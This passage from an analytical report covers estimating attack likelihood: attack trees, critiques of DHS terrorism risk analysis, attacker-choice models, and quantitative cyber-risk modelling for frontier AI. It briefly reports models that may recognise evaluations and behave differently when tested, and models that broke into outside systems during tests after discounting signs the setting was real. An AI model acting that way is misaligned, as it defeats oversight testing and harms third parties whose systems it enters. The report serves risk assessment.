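At "and" nodes, dependence can make the true figure higher than the product. Suppose there is an even chance that the neighbour has a skilled team. A skilled team gets in 45% of the time and then goes unnoticed 70% of the time, and an unskilled team manages 9% and 10%. The averages are 27% and 40%, as in the tree, and multiplying them gives 11%. Working out each case separately and averaging gives 16%, because the team that gets in is usually the skilled one. The office can avoid this mistake by asking the panel how often an intruder who has already got in would go unnoticed,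 or by making the team's skill a separate branch. (Bayesian networks, which attach conditional probabilities to linked events, do the same thing more generally.)

### Checking the tree against tests

Bryant proposes recording the tree's predictions before a cyber test and comparing them with what the testers achieve. If red teams tried the software-flaw route at 20 similar stations, the 15% estimate would predict about three successes. If that estimate were correct, ten or more successes would occur in only about one in 4,000 sets of 20 tests.

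However, Bryant's tree describes a notional drone, and he leaves validation on real complex systems to future research. He also accepts that what matters to DoD is whether such trees lead to better decisions than five-by-five matrices.

### The objection from the National Research Council

US officials have long estimated terrorism risk by multiplying three similar factors under different names: threat (the chance of an attack), vulnerability (the chance that it succeeds) and consequence. In 2006 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) used a method of this kind, called probabilistic risk analysis, to rank 28 biological agents by risk. Engineers had developed the method to study accidents in nuclear reactors.

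The National Research Council's *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk* says the DHS tree had 17 stages, including the choice of target, the choice of agent and how to spread it. Experts supplied probabilities for every stage, and the tree treated the terrorists' decisions as random events, much as a reactor study treats a pump failure. Each agent could in theory have up to 350 million paths, but the largest tree DHS reported had 192,928 scenarios.

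In 2008 the National Research Council committee that reviewed this work objected that terrorists watch the defences and choose whatever best serves their goals. It wrote that the probability of a choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input". The committee also found mathematical mistakes and needless complexity, and advised against using the assessment for decisions until DHS had corrected it.

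A second committee of the National Research Council reviewed DHS's risk analysis as a whole in 2010. It accepted dividing risk into threat, vulnerability and consequence as sensible, and judged DHS's models of floods, hurricanes and earthquakes to be near the state of the art. But it called multiplying the three factors "not an adequate calculation tool" for terrorism, because a change in one can alter the others. Unlike a storm, an attacker can respond to stronger defenses at one target by choosing another. The committee conceded that analysts could in principle estimate probabilities that allow for this dependence and still multiply them, but it saw no equally simple way to represent the attacker's reactions.

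The committee also found that some DHS calculations were far cruder than they looked. DHS's Federal Emergency Management Agency set vulnerability to 1 in its grant formula and usually gave threat a weight of only 20%, so the result mostly reflected population. In another example, hypothetical security improvements in Chicago raised an index from 52.48 to 68.78, which the analysts called a 31.06% decrease in vulnerability. The committee noted that if such scores are accurate only to within 20%, the first could actually be higher than the second.

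Parnell, Borio and colleagues (2008) restated the 2008 committee's case in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, using the attacks of September 11, 2001 as an example. They argued that experts would have given small probabilities to attackers choosing the World Trade Center as a target and aircraft as weapons. Multiplying these probabilities would have made the risk look insignificant, even though the attackers chose the plan that suited them.

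That illustration is weaker than it looks. Given what the defenders knew, they may have been right to assign a small probability to one exact plot, even though the attackers were certain of their own plan. A complete tree also adds up the risk from all the other plots. The more serious problem is that the probabilities change after the defender acts, and two examples from a later article show this better.

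Gerald Brown, a member of the 2008 committee, and Louis Anthony Cox give an example in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011) of an attacker who has the resources for only one of two attacks. Attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people. The defender can cut the deaths from one of them to 100,000, or the deaths from both to 200,000. If the attacker must choose on these odds, it will choose B, so the defender should protect against B alone.

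But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work. There is a 60% chance that it will, and otherwise the attacker switches to A. Protecting only against B saves 0.6 × 900,000, or 540,000 lives on average. Splitting the protection saves 0.6 × 800,000 plus 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000, or 576,000. The defender's estimates of 30% and 60% were correct, but using them without considering what the attacker could learn led to the worse decision.

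The other example shows how past success rates can mislead:

| Attackers | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All together | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

B works better for both groups, and A looks more dangerous in the bottom row only because the elite attackers nearly always used it. A defender who has only that row would strengthen the defences against A, and if that pushes each group towards B, the share of attacks that succeed roughly doubles. The example is a good warning against trusting pooled records, but it doesn't fit well with an attacker who always picks the best option, because the elite group chose the less successful attack 1,000 times out of 1,011.

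### How DHS replied

DHS responded to a draft of the 2008 report with a technical review, writing that the intelligence analysts had already considered terrorists' goals and decisions when they gave their probabilities (DHS, 2008). One committee member had said at a meeting that analysts might well do this. If they did, their probabilities already took the attacker's intelligence into account.

They also objected that the committee's proposed models assume terrorists know which choices will cause the most damage, although the US government can't always predict that itself. A realistic model would need data on what damage the terrorists expect, which DHS didn't have. DHS also ran a simpler analysis in parallel, based on several weighted criteria, and it confirmed 75% to 80% of the ranking. This is some evidence that the ranking didn't depend on the complicated tree, but not that the ranking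 was right, because two analyses by the same department can rest on the same mistaken beliefs about terrorists.

DHS partly disputed the verdict. It complained that the committee's interim report had called the method adequate but incomplete, while the final report rejected it for problems the committee already knew about. DHS admitted to one mathematical error, which it said had no effect on the results. It later promised, in its *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report* (2008), to adopt all recommendations that were "credible, substantiated and actionable".

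Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt wrote a defence of probabilistic analysis that DHS (2008) attached to its review. They argue that analysts can estimate the chance of each attack given today's defences, and estimate it again whenever the defences change. They also think relative judgments are easier than absolute ones. For instance, many people would agree that a dirty bomb is more likely than a nuclear explosion, even if they can't give a probability for either.

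Ezell and von Winterfeldt also asked seven risk specialists, five of whom agreed that probabilistic analysis and event trees are useful for terrorism. The other two, Vicki Bier and Yacov Haimes, had reservations about using probabilistic analysis alone, but wanted to supplement it with other methods rather than replace it. The seven were not necessarily familiar with the DHS assessment, so their answers support the general method more than the way DHS had used it.

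Two years later, Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) made the argument in a journal article, *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*. They held that basing a probability on current knowledge is fundamentally the same for terrorism as for natural hazards. Steven Bennett had managed the DHS assessment. Brown and Cox set out to refute the article's claim.

Brown and Cox have the stronger argument on that point, because an attacker, unlike an earthquake, can learn about the target. But they go too far when they cite research to argue that experts' forecasts of other countries' actions are slightly worse than random guesses. The Canadian intelligence analysts did far better than that. The two sides also agreed more than their tone suggests. The 2008 committee asked DHS to explore models of the attacker in addition to event trees, and Ezell and von Winterfeldt agreed that terrorism calls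 for several methods, including game theory.

The proposal to estimate again after each change is sound advice for the drone office, but easy to neglect. The tree's attempt probabilities apply to a neighbour facing the present defences. If the office spends $2 million on the ground station and leaves every attempt probability unchanged, it is assuming that the neighbour won't notice the improvement or won't respond to it.

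Bryant avoids most of the objection by estimating only the chance of success, but that chance can also depend on the attacker's choices. Brown and Cox describe a patient attacker who waits until the odds are good. Suppose a break-in works 5% of the time on most days and 60% of the time on the one day in ten when the station installs an update. A red team that tests on random days will measure a success rate of about 10%, but an attacker who waits for an update will succeed 60% of the time.

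### Modelling the attacker's choice

The alternative is to model the attacker's decisions. The National Research Council's *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* outlines three ways to do this. The first keeps the event tree but assumes that terrorists make each decision to maximize expected damage. In the second, the defender invests, the attacker sees the investments and picks the most damaging attack, and the defender then uses what it has bought to limit the damage. The third uses game theory and allows for random variation in the damage. The committee admitted that perhaps none of the three is adequate alone.

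A small version of the three-move model fits the drone example. Suppose war has begun and the neighbour will use either the intrusion or patterned camouflage, but not both. To keep the sums simple, the office returns to its first guesses of 10% and 20% for success. It also assumes that the neighbour ignores the price, as in the earlier check on wealthy states. The neighbour's net gain is then $6 million from the intrusion ($8 million minus $2 million for the risk of exposure) and $5 million from camouflage.

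The army has $2 million for protection. Each million spent on a path halves that attack's chance of success.

| Where the $2 million goes | Net gain, intrusion | Net gain, camouflage | Neighbour chooses | Army's loss if the neighbour sticks to the intrusion | Army's loss if it can switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | $6m | $5m | Intrusion | 8% | 8% |
| All on the station | $0 | $5m | Camouflage | 2% | 5% |
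| Half on each path | $2m | $2.5m | Camouflage | 4% | 2.5% |

An office that treats the neighbour's choice as fixed would spend everything on the station and expect to lose 2% of the drones' capability. But the neighbour would switch to camouflage, and the real loss would be 5%. Splitting the money would cut the loss to 2.5%. Spending the second million on the station would not reduce the loss, because the first is enough to make the neighbour switch.

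In this table the neighbour's choice is certain, but the office doesn't really know how much the neighbour fears exposure, so it can use the model to estimate a probability instead. With the present defences, the neighbour prefers the intrusion if the expected cost of exposure is below $3 million. If the intelligence staff think there's a 70% chance the cost is that low, the model gives a 70% chance of the intrusion and a 30% chance of camouflage. After the split, the neighbour prefers the intrusion only if the cost is below $1.5 million. If the staff give that a 40% chance, the expected loss is 0.4 × 4% + 0.6 × 2.5%, or 3.1%. With all the money on the station, the neighbour always chooses camouflage and the loss stays at 5%.

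The 70% is now an output, as the committee wanted, but it comes from another judgment about the neighbour. The office now has to judge how much the neighbour fears exposure, rather than whether it will choose the intrusion. The new question is better in one respect, because the answer should stay much the same when the defences change, but it may be just as hard to answer.

A model of this kind also needs an assumption about what the attacker wants. The 2008 committee assumed that terrorists roughly want to maximise whatever the defender wants to minimise, and cited a captured al-Qaeda manual as support. If the attacker wants something else, the defender does no worse than the model predicts, provided the defender has correctly estimated the damage from each attack. The assumption is therefore cautious, but it can also be expensive, because the army may pay to protect against an attack that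 the neighbour would never choose.

The model also assumes that the attacker learns of any change in the defences. If the neighbour never learns that the station has better protection, it will attack the station anyway, and putting all the money there would have been right. The model leaves out any attack the office hasn't thought of and, on its own, it also leaves out direct evidence, such as the agent's report of patterned nets in front of a captured drone camera. It makes sense to use the intelligence estimates for the present defences and the decision model to work out how those estimates would change after each possible investment.

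### Deciding without a precise figure

Brown and Cox recommend a way to choose without agreeing on one set of probabilities. The defender lists all the probabilities that fit what it knows, works out the worst expected loss for each option, and picks the option where that loss is smallest. In the last table, the worst expected loss is 8% if the army does nothing, 5% if it spends everything on the station and 4% if it splits the money, so the office can choose the split without knowing whether the neighbour will switch.

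The result depends heavily on which attacks are on the list. Under the office's first guesses, an attempt on the labels, if it were certain to happen, would reduce the capability by 20%, so the labels would be the worst case whichever of these options the army chose. Under the values in the tree, an attempt would reduce it by about 1% (0.20 × 0.10 × 0.50). The method doesn't need attempt probabilities, but it makes good tests of whether attempts succeed more important.

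For a single purchase, the office can turn the question around. It doesn't have to ask how likely the attack is, only whether the attack is likely enough to justify the money:

break-even likelihood = cost ÷ (loss × share of the risk removed)

If a test costs $2 million, a successful attack would cost $100 million, and the test leads to fixes that halve the risk, the break-even likelihood is 2/(100 × 0.5), or 4%. The test is worth its cost if the attack is more likely than that. Experts who estimate 10% and 30% can both approve the test without settling their disagreement.

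Suppose losing the drones' whole capability in a war would cost the army $400 million. A successful camouflage attack would then cost $100 million, poisoned labels $200 million and the intrusion $320 million. For a $2 million test that halves the risk, the office can compare the break-even point with the average likelihood from the tree:

| Path | Break-even likelihood | Average likelihood in a year of war |
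|---|---|---|
| Poisoned labels | 2% | 0.3% |
| Patterned camouflage | 4% | 5.2% |
| Ground-station intrusion | 1.25% | 2.1% |

If war were certain, the tests for camouflage and the intrusion would be worth their cost, but the test for the labels would not. Since it is not, the office also has to estimate how likely a year of war is while the fixes remain useful. The intrusion test is worth its cost if that chance is above about 58%, and the camouflage test if it is above about 77%. If the chance is only 30%, the office should pay no more than about $1 million for the intrusion test and $0.8 million for the camouflage test.

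The share of the risk removed is also a guess, and the neighbour's reaction can lower it. In the earlier example, halving the intrusion's chance of success would cut the army's loss from 8% to 4% if the neighbour stuck to that attack. But the neighbour would switch to camouflage, so the loss would fall only to 5%. In the $100 million case, lowering the share of the risk removed from 50% to 37.5% raises the break-even likelihood from 4% to about 5.3%.

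The break-even point also helps the office decide where to look for more evidence. As Brown and Cox note, information that can't change a decision has no value, however much it improves a forecast. If war looks very likely, camouflage is close enough to its break-even point for a few more flights to change the decision. The average for the labels would have to rise about sixfold to change the decision, so another round of interviews about the neighbour's recruiters is probably not worth doing. A retraining test might be worth doing, because if it showed that the neighbour could reliably plant a trigger, the estimated chance that the poisoning works could rise from 10% to nearly 100%.

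## How the problem compares with risk estimation for frontier AI

Companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier models, have a problem much like the drone office's. Before they release a model, they must judge how much harm it could do, for instance by helping criminals hack companies or by hacking them itself. Regulators must then decide whether the company's answer is good enough. Neither has many past cases to count, because each model is new and the worst harms have never happened.

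Most of these companies have so far avoided estimating probabilities. They test what a model can do and add safeguards once it passes a set level. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares the levels that companies have published for hacking. Several depend on words such as "meaningful" or "significant", which have the same defect as a rating of "medium". A few contain numbers. For example, the AI company Magic treats a model as critical if it cuts an expert attacker's cost of finding new software flaws by a factor of ten. That threshold doesn't cover how many attackers would make use of the saving, so it isn't a likelihood either.

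### What the EU asks for

The European Union asks frontier developers for more than capability tests. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) describes the Code as a voluntary tool, written by 13 independent experts, that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the Code's safety and security chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. The people who led the drafting assumed the chapter would apply to only 5 to 15 companies.

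The *Safety & Security Chapter* (Future of Life Institute) requires a company to identify the large-scale risks from its model, analyse each one and decide whether it is acceptable. If a risk is unacceptable, the company adds safeguards and starts again. It must complete this process at least once before putting the model on the market. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its models have reached so far, and may give the estimate as a probability distribution.

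The Code calls for both risk modelling, which traces how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and risk estimation, which attaches a likelihood and a severity to each route. It asks for "state of the art" methods, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that it doesn't define them and that specialists disagree about what the state of the art is. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) found the field fragmented between capability tests, written safety arguments and partial numerical studies. One company could therefore submit a coloured matrix and another a simulation, and each could call its method state of the art. The chapter does allow a less advanced method if it can conclusively rule out a risk, but that helps little with risks nobody has measured.

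### Nine models of AI-assisted attacks

One detailed attempt to supply numbers comes from the research organisation SaferAI and its partners. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a leading state. They chose them by combining types of attacker (using RAND's OC levels), target and method, and preferred combinations that are common, realistic and likely to benefit from AI. Each model has four factors:

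expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 100 criminal groups each attack 20 small firms a year, 5% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI raises each of these four factors by half, the damage rises to about $101 million, because 1.5⁴ is about 5.06. A company that looked at each factor separately might not find any of the increases alarming.

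The team first estimated a baseline, the damage they would expect if attackers got no real help from AI. Their data came from security firms, police, government agencies and the press, and mostly covered the previous two or three years. An expert reviewed each model. To estimate the chance that an attack would succeed, the team split it into steps from MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue and estimated the chance of each step succeeding if the one before it had.

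They considered attack trees like Bryant's but decided against them. A tree describes one network, and they needed an average over thousands of different ones. Using trees for that would have required too many expert estimates. The drone office has only one ground station to protect, so a tree suits it better.

Next, the team estimated uplift, the increase in an attacker's ability that comes from using AI. Researchers can measure uplift directly by having some people attempt attacks with AI and others without, but such trials are expensive, and nobody can run one with a hostile state's best spies. The team instead used two benchmarks, Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which contains 40 real software flaws that people had reported for a reward. They asked experts questions such as how many groups would attempt a given type of attack in a year if an AI system could solve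 a particular task and all the easier ones.

No data link a benchmark score to the number of criminals, so experts have to estimate that link entirely by judgment. The team also assumes that every attacker has full access to the AI's abilities and that defenders don't improve, both of which raise the estimates.

### What nine experts disagreed about

The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed. The experts made estimates for one scenario, in which criminals lock and steal the data of small companies and demand a ransom. A full set was 50 estimates per expert, covering ten factors with five benchmark tasks for each, and every estimate came with a range and reasons. The experts answered alone, discussed their answers online and then answered again, as in the IDEA method.

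The experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, varied far more than their estimates of probabilities, and the spread in the quantities grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. The probabilities varied less partly because they can't exceed 100%. If an attack already succeeds 40% of the time, AI can make it at most 2.5 times as successful, but one expert can expect 120 groups to attack and another 2,000. The total is the product of these estimates, so the ones on which the experts disagreed most also affect it most.

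Some answers suggest that the task was too hard for the experts. One gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, apparently without considering the baseline. Another gave the same estimate for every task, easy or hard. Murray and colleagues also checked whether each expert gave wider ranges on questions where their estimate was further from the group's average. The correlation averaged 0.38 but varied from 0.08 to 0.8 between experts, so some hardly adjusted their ranges at all. Because this check only compares the experts with one another, it can't show whether the group as a whole was right.

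### Language models in place of experts

The other eight scenarios would have taken experts many more weeks, so the team simulated experts with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from 2025. They gave it five written descriptions of cybersecurity specialists and had it answer as each of them. One human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

Human and simulated experts both estimated the ransomware scenario, so their answers can be compared. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities were as much as 70% lower. If all three quantities in the formula were 70% lower, the total would be 0.3³, or about one thirty-seventh, of the human figure. The two groups' estimates of the increase in risk actually differed by more than tenfold in some cases.

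The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the human experts did. This may reflect shared errors rather than accuracy, because all five were the same model with different instructions, and averaging their estimates would not remove errors they share. In some cases the simulated experts expected less uplift from an AI that could solve a harder task, even though the instructions said it could also solve the easier ones.

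For AI as it was in October 2025, the models showed more damage than the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. In the other two, ransomware against large companies and espionage by a leading state, they showed less. The simulated experts' explanation was that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But the team found another cause in the way the estimates became averages. For quantities, they used this formula:

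mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose the baseline number of attackers is most likely 10 but could be anything from 5 to 100, which gives a mean of about 24. A simulated expert's estimate is that AI will attract a few more attackers, with a most likely number of 12, a range of 8 to 16 and a mean of 12. The most likely number has gone up by a fifth, but the mean has halved, only because the new range leaves out the small chance of a very high number.

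Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and recommend against using the exact numbers for decisions "at this time". They think the numbers can still help with comparisons, such as which risks to deal with first. Such comparisons are reasonable where the human and simulated experts agree, but a ranking of all nine scenarios is doubtful because the narrow ranges lowered the results for some scenarios more than others.

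A newer language model might do better, but there are no outcomes here to score it against, as there were in the forecasting contests. Jackson and colleagues report another concern from the expert workshop on risk modelling: a language model that estimates the risk from language models is assessing its own kind of system, and its errors may be biased towards one answer. A company that used its current model to assess the next one would also have a conflict of interest.

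### A network of causes

In January 2026, Jackson and colleagues recommended using Bayesian networks to judge whether an AI model has crossed a risk threshold. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity affects another. Murray's team also stored their models as Bayesian networks, but those models follow a single attack from start to finish and give a result in dollars. The proposal from Jackson and colleagues covers a wider set of causes, including defences, and gives the probability that the risk is low, medium, high or intolerable.

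A network with three nodes shows how it works. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model can run a break-in without help. If it can, there is a 60% chance that attacks become much more frequent, and if it can't, the chance is 10%:

0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 20%

The developer then gives the model a test that 80% of capable models and 20% of the others would pass, and the model passes. The chance that the model is capable rises from 20% to 50%, and the chance of much more frequent attacks rises to 35%. The developer can also use the network to reason from effects to causes. Without the test result, if attacks did become much more frequent, the chance that the model was capable would be 0.12/0.20, or 60%.

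The network counts expert opinion as a certain amount of data, just as a prior can count as ten system-years of data.

The number of probabilities needed rises quickly as the network grows. A node with four causes that have three possible states each needs probabilities for 81 combinations, and a fifth such cause raises that to 243. Bryant cut the number of factors in his model for the same reason. Standard networks also can't contain loops. They can show that better alarms make an intrusion less likely to succeed, but not that the attacker notices the alarms and switches to camouflage, which makes the army change its plans again. The National Research Council's objection to event trees therefore applies to these networks too, unless somebody adds a model of the attacker's choice.

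The January paper adapts several tests for judging a network. Experts can check whether its structure fits known attack patterns, whether it omits important variables and whether its results agree with those of red teams. These tests mostly measure agreement with what specialists already believe. A stronger test is whether the network, given only earlier data, would have predicted later incidents. The paper's examples are two hacking campaigns from 2025, but anyone building a network now already knows about both. Two events are also too few to confirm or refute the network's probabilities.

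### How to check a model of something that has not happened

The workshop paper draws on a meeting of 22 experts, and its authors include people behind both proposals. The experts considered validation one of the least developed parts of the field. Insurers can compare a flood model with flood records, but there are no records of AI catastrophes, and AI risk models are meant to prevent them. The experts did not settle what standard of proof would be enough.

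The experts suggested partial checks. An analyst can vary each input and see whether the result changes. If doubling the number of attempts hardly affects which safeguard ranks best, an error in that input matters less. Researchers can also test single parts of a risk model, for example by comparing the predicted uplift for beginners with the uplift measured in a trial where beginners attempt a hacking task with and without AI. Listing the model's assumptions, with the evidence for each, makes it easier to see which ones a new event has overturned. For this reason, they preferred to update a risk model when something important changes, not only on fixed dates.

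They also expected the field to need several models of the same risk. Two models might differ by a factor of ten on yearly damage and still rank three safeguards in the same order, which may be all a decision requires. Such agreement is weaker evidence if both models use the same benchmarks and the same few experts.

Most current models treat their inputs as independent, though an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Few teams try to estimate how every pair of inputs is related, because five inputs make 10 pairs and ten make 45. The models also cover only some of the ways harm could happen. The workshop paper suggests reading many of their totals as lower bounds, which can help to choose between safeguards but can't show that an AI model is safe. The drone office's figure of just under 3% has the same limitation, because it is the chance that at least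 one of three attacks succeeds, and the neighbour may know a fourth.

For common crimes, observed damage can still show that a prediction was wrong. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts ten times the baseline damage. If real-world damage doesn't rise, the model needs review. This check will get harder once most criminals use AI, because nobody will be able to observe how much damage they would do without it.

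The same paper mentions a much stricter standard. US aviation rules require any failure that would bring down an airliner to occur less than once per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence would take three billion flight hours without such a failure. The drone programme's thirty aircraft, flying day and night, would need more than 11,000 years. Nobody can show that a rate is that low by waiting for incidents, in aviation or AI. Aviation engineers estimate it by combining the measured failure rates of parts, but no such rates exist for attackers.

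### The two problems side by side

| Part of the estimate | Drone programme | Frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Whether one opponent attacks one target | How many attackers there are worldwide and how often each one tries |
| Success | Attacks on a copy of its own system | Benchmarks, and trials with and without AI |
| Cost | What the attack costs compared with the opponent's next best method | How much the model saves an attacker |
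| Experts | Intelligence staff and engineers | People who know both AI and crime, forecasters, simulated experts |
| Tests | Red teams and test flights | Red teams, hacking puzzles, simulated networks |

The formulas for the two problems are nearly the same. In a framework by Wisakanto and others, which Murray and colleagues describe, the probability of harm is the chance that a dangerous ability exists, times the chance that somebody misuses it, times the chance that the misuse does harm. These three factors correspond to capability, intent and success in intelligence analysis.

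Both kinds of estimate also consider how much AI lowers an attacker's costs. Rodriguez and others used more than 12,000 incidents to identify typical attacks, looked for the steps that take at least a tenth of an attacker's resources, and measured how much AI reduces the cost of those steps. The drone office did a simpler version of this by working out how much cheaper AI makes an intrusion.

Experts with the right combination of knowledge are also scarce in both fields. The drone office has engineers who know the model and intelligence staff who know the neighbour, but nobody who knows both. Developers need people who understand AI and also know about ransomware or biological warfare. Such people are rare, and 34 of the 43 whom Murray's team approached did not take part.

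The drone programme, however, has to estimate who will attack the target it defends, and it has to deal with the whole risk, whatever the cause. A frontier AI developer estimates how much its product adds to the risk of attacks on everyone else, so it can ignore most of the baseline risk, which would exist without the product.

A developer's estimate is also an average over many events. If criminals launch 2,000 attacks a year, the share that succeeds is fairly stable, and developers can use next year's figures to check whether an estimate was far off. The neighbour, however, may try to enter the drone programme's ground station once or never. Developers therefore have the easier problem for common crimes, but not for rare disasters such as an attack with a new germ. Murray and colleagues note that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on their rate, which is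 again the argument from an empty record.

Developers must also consider what a model might do without any attacker. They can test the same model in the same situation thousands of times, which no intelligence service can do with an opponent. If a model behaves well in 10,000 independent trials, the 95% upper bound on misbehaviour is 0.03% per trial. But a widely used model might perform a million similar tasks a day, and at that rate it would misbehave 300 times a day. The bound also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Workshop participants were concerned that models can recognise an evaluation, in which case the trials measure only how a model behaves when it knows it is being tested.

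### Usage records and intelligence reports

A developer that runs its model on its own servers can see what people ask it to do. Suppose it finds 20 hacking campaigns among 10 million users, and its monitoring catches 40% of the test accounts it plants to imitate hackers. The best estimate is then 50 campaigns, or five per million users. The drone office can measure detection in the same way with unannounced red-team attacks, but it has no record of what the neighbour asked for, tried and abandoned.

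Usage records have gaps too. They don't cover attackers who run an open model on their own computers or use a competitor's model. They also begin only when someone starts using the model, whereas a spy or an intercepted message may reveal a plan months earlier. The neighbour's intelligence service has good reason to keep its most sensitive work off a foreign company's servers, so the records may miss the most dangerous attackers.

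The two kinds of evidence would be more useful if combined, but companies fear lawsuits and armed forces protect their sources. Workshop participants supported sharing risk models' general findings widely but restricting detailed scenarios, numbers and parts of the models' structure to trusted technical bodies. They also pointed to NASA's system for aviation safety reports, which began because companies were reluctant to report directly to their regulator. A similar system for AI could accept a report from a drone programme without publishing which camouflage had worked.

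### What rate the frontier incidents support

Public cases involving frontier models are accumulating. In a January 2026 paper, Jackson and colleagues recount two that Anthropic investigated in 2025. In one, a criminal with little technical skill used an AI coding agent to break into 17 organisations within a month, steal their data and demand up to $500,000. In the other, a Chinese state-sponsored group had AI carry out 80% to 90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign against companies and government agencies.

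These cases don't give a rate, because an analyst could count them as two campaigns or as at least 18 victims, and nobody knows how many attackers tried something similar. They are more useful as evidence about cost. The drone office assumed that AI could do 80% of the work of an intrusion, and the spying campaign shows that this is realistic, at least for a state attacking ordinary networks. The match isn't exact, because a share of the tactical work is not the same as a share of the cost.

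In 2026, AI models entered real systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its models broke into outside systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered companies' systems during tests.

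To turn four cases into a rate, an analyst needs to know how many tests there were. With an invented total of 100,000, the rate would be 0.004% per test, with a 95% interval of about 0.001% to 0.01%. But a model can enter an outside system only if the test has a connection to one. If only 40 of the tests had a live connection (also an invented number), the rate among those would be 10%, with an interval of about 3% to 24%. The first rate measures how often this kind of accident happens in testing, and the second measures how often a model enters an outside system when it has a connection to one. Even with the true totals, the intervals would be too narrow, because tests that share a task and a configuration mistake are not independent.

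The drone office can't use any of these figures to estimate how often to expect an attempted attack, because no opponent was deciding whether to attack in the test cases. The cases do show that capable models can get into real networks, which is relevant to the probability that an attempt succeeds. They also show that the isolation between a test and the outside world can fail without anybody noticing at first. An office that uses AI agents as a red team against its ground station should check that isolation before the test.

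### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

An estimate leads to a decision only when somebody compares it with a threshold. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI companies and AI safety organisations are taking over the choice of thresholds and weakening them, including for military use. They base the argument on the work of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found risk analysis. Starr held that in a democracy, specialists estimate a risk and society decides how much of it to accept. He suggested an upper limit for nuclear power of 100 deaths a year per million people, and a target of 0.1.

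Nobody has set such limits for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West say that companies have filled the gap with general tests of ability and with new meanings for old terms. In engineering, a safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for one use. Some companies now use the term for claims about a model in general, such as that it will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe". A military buyer who sees the term may think that the system has met the engineering standard. The companies justify haste by pointing to a race with China, but models adopted in haste bring new weaknesses that China could exploit, which is the "self-fulfilling prophecy" in the paper's subtitle.

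As a contrast, the authors cite safety integrity levels, which limit how often a protective system may fail when it is needed. The rule of three gives the number of trials without a single failure that would support each level with 95% confidence:

| Level | Highest permitted chance of failure | Trials needed without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30 |
| 2 | 1% | 300 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3,000 |
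| 4 | 0.01% | 30,000 |

In the invented example of the drone office, the model missed 10 of 40 vehicles under plain sheets during test flights. If finding vehicles were a protective function, the model would not meet even the lowest level, even with no opponent trying to deceive it.

The people who build risk models agree with much of this. Murray's team and both of Jackson's papers also say that tests of ability don't measure risk, and Jackson and colleagues write that defining intolerable risk is a question for society, not statistics. The two sides disagree about the remedy. Khlaaf and Myers West want to keep the established methods, while the workshop paper argues that those methods assume engineers can list the ways a system may fail, which they can't do for a general-purpose model. Khlaaf and Myers West reply, in effect, that people should assess a model only for a stated use. That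 works for a program that finds vehicles in drone video, but it is much harder for a chatbot that staff officers use for whatever tasks come up.

The engineering levels also fit attacks badly. They are based on a steady failure rate, but an attacker looks for an input that makes the system fail and then uses it every time. A detector could pass 3,000 trials with ordinary vehicles and still miss every vehicle that carries a certain pattern. Trials against a red team would be a better basis for an estimate, but they count as evidence only until the attackers improve.

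A commander might object that the alternative to a flawed detector is a tired analyst. If the analyst misses 30% of vehicles and the detector misses 25%, people also die while the military waits for a better detector. Khlaaf and Myers West reject average human performance as a threshold because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. Their concern is valid, since thirty drones running the same model can all miss the same launcher, while thirty analysts probably won't. Analysts and detectors should still be compared, with shared failures included.

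Some of their claims about ability are out of date. In April 2025 they wrote that the neural networks behind current models can't solve tasks outside their training data. Since then, AI has solved mathematical problems that no person had solved. That doesn't show that a detector will work in smoke and mud or against deception, so their demand for tests under battlefield conditions still holds. Their evidence that thresholds are falling is mostly changed language, general-purpose tests and the use of poorly tested systems in war, rather than a numerical limit that an armed force has relaxed, and it is hard to show that anyone lowered a limit where none existed.

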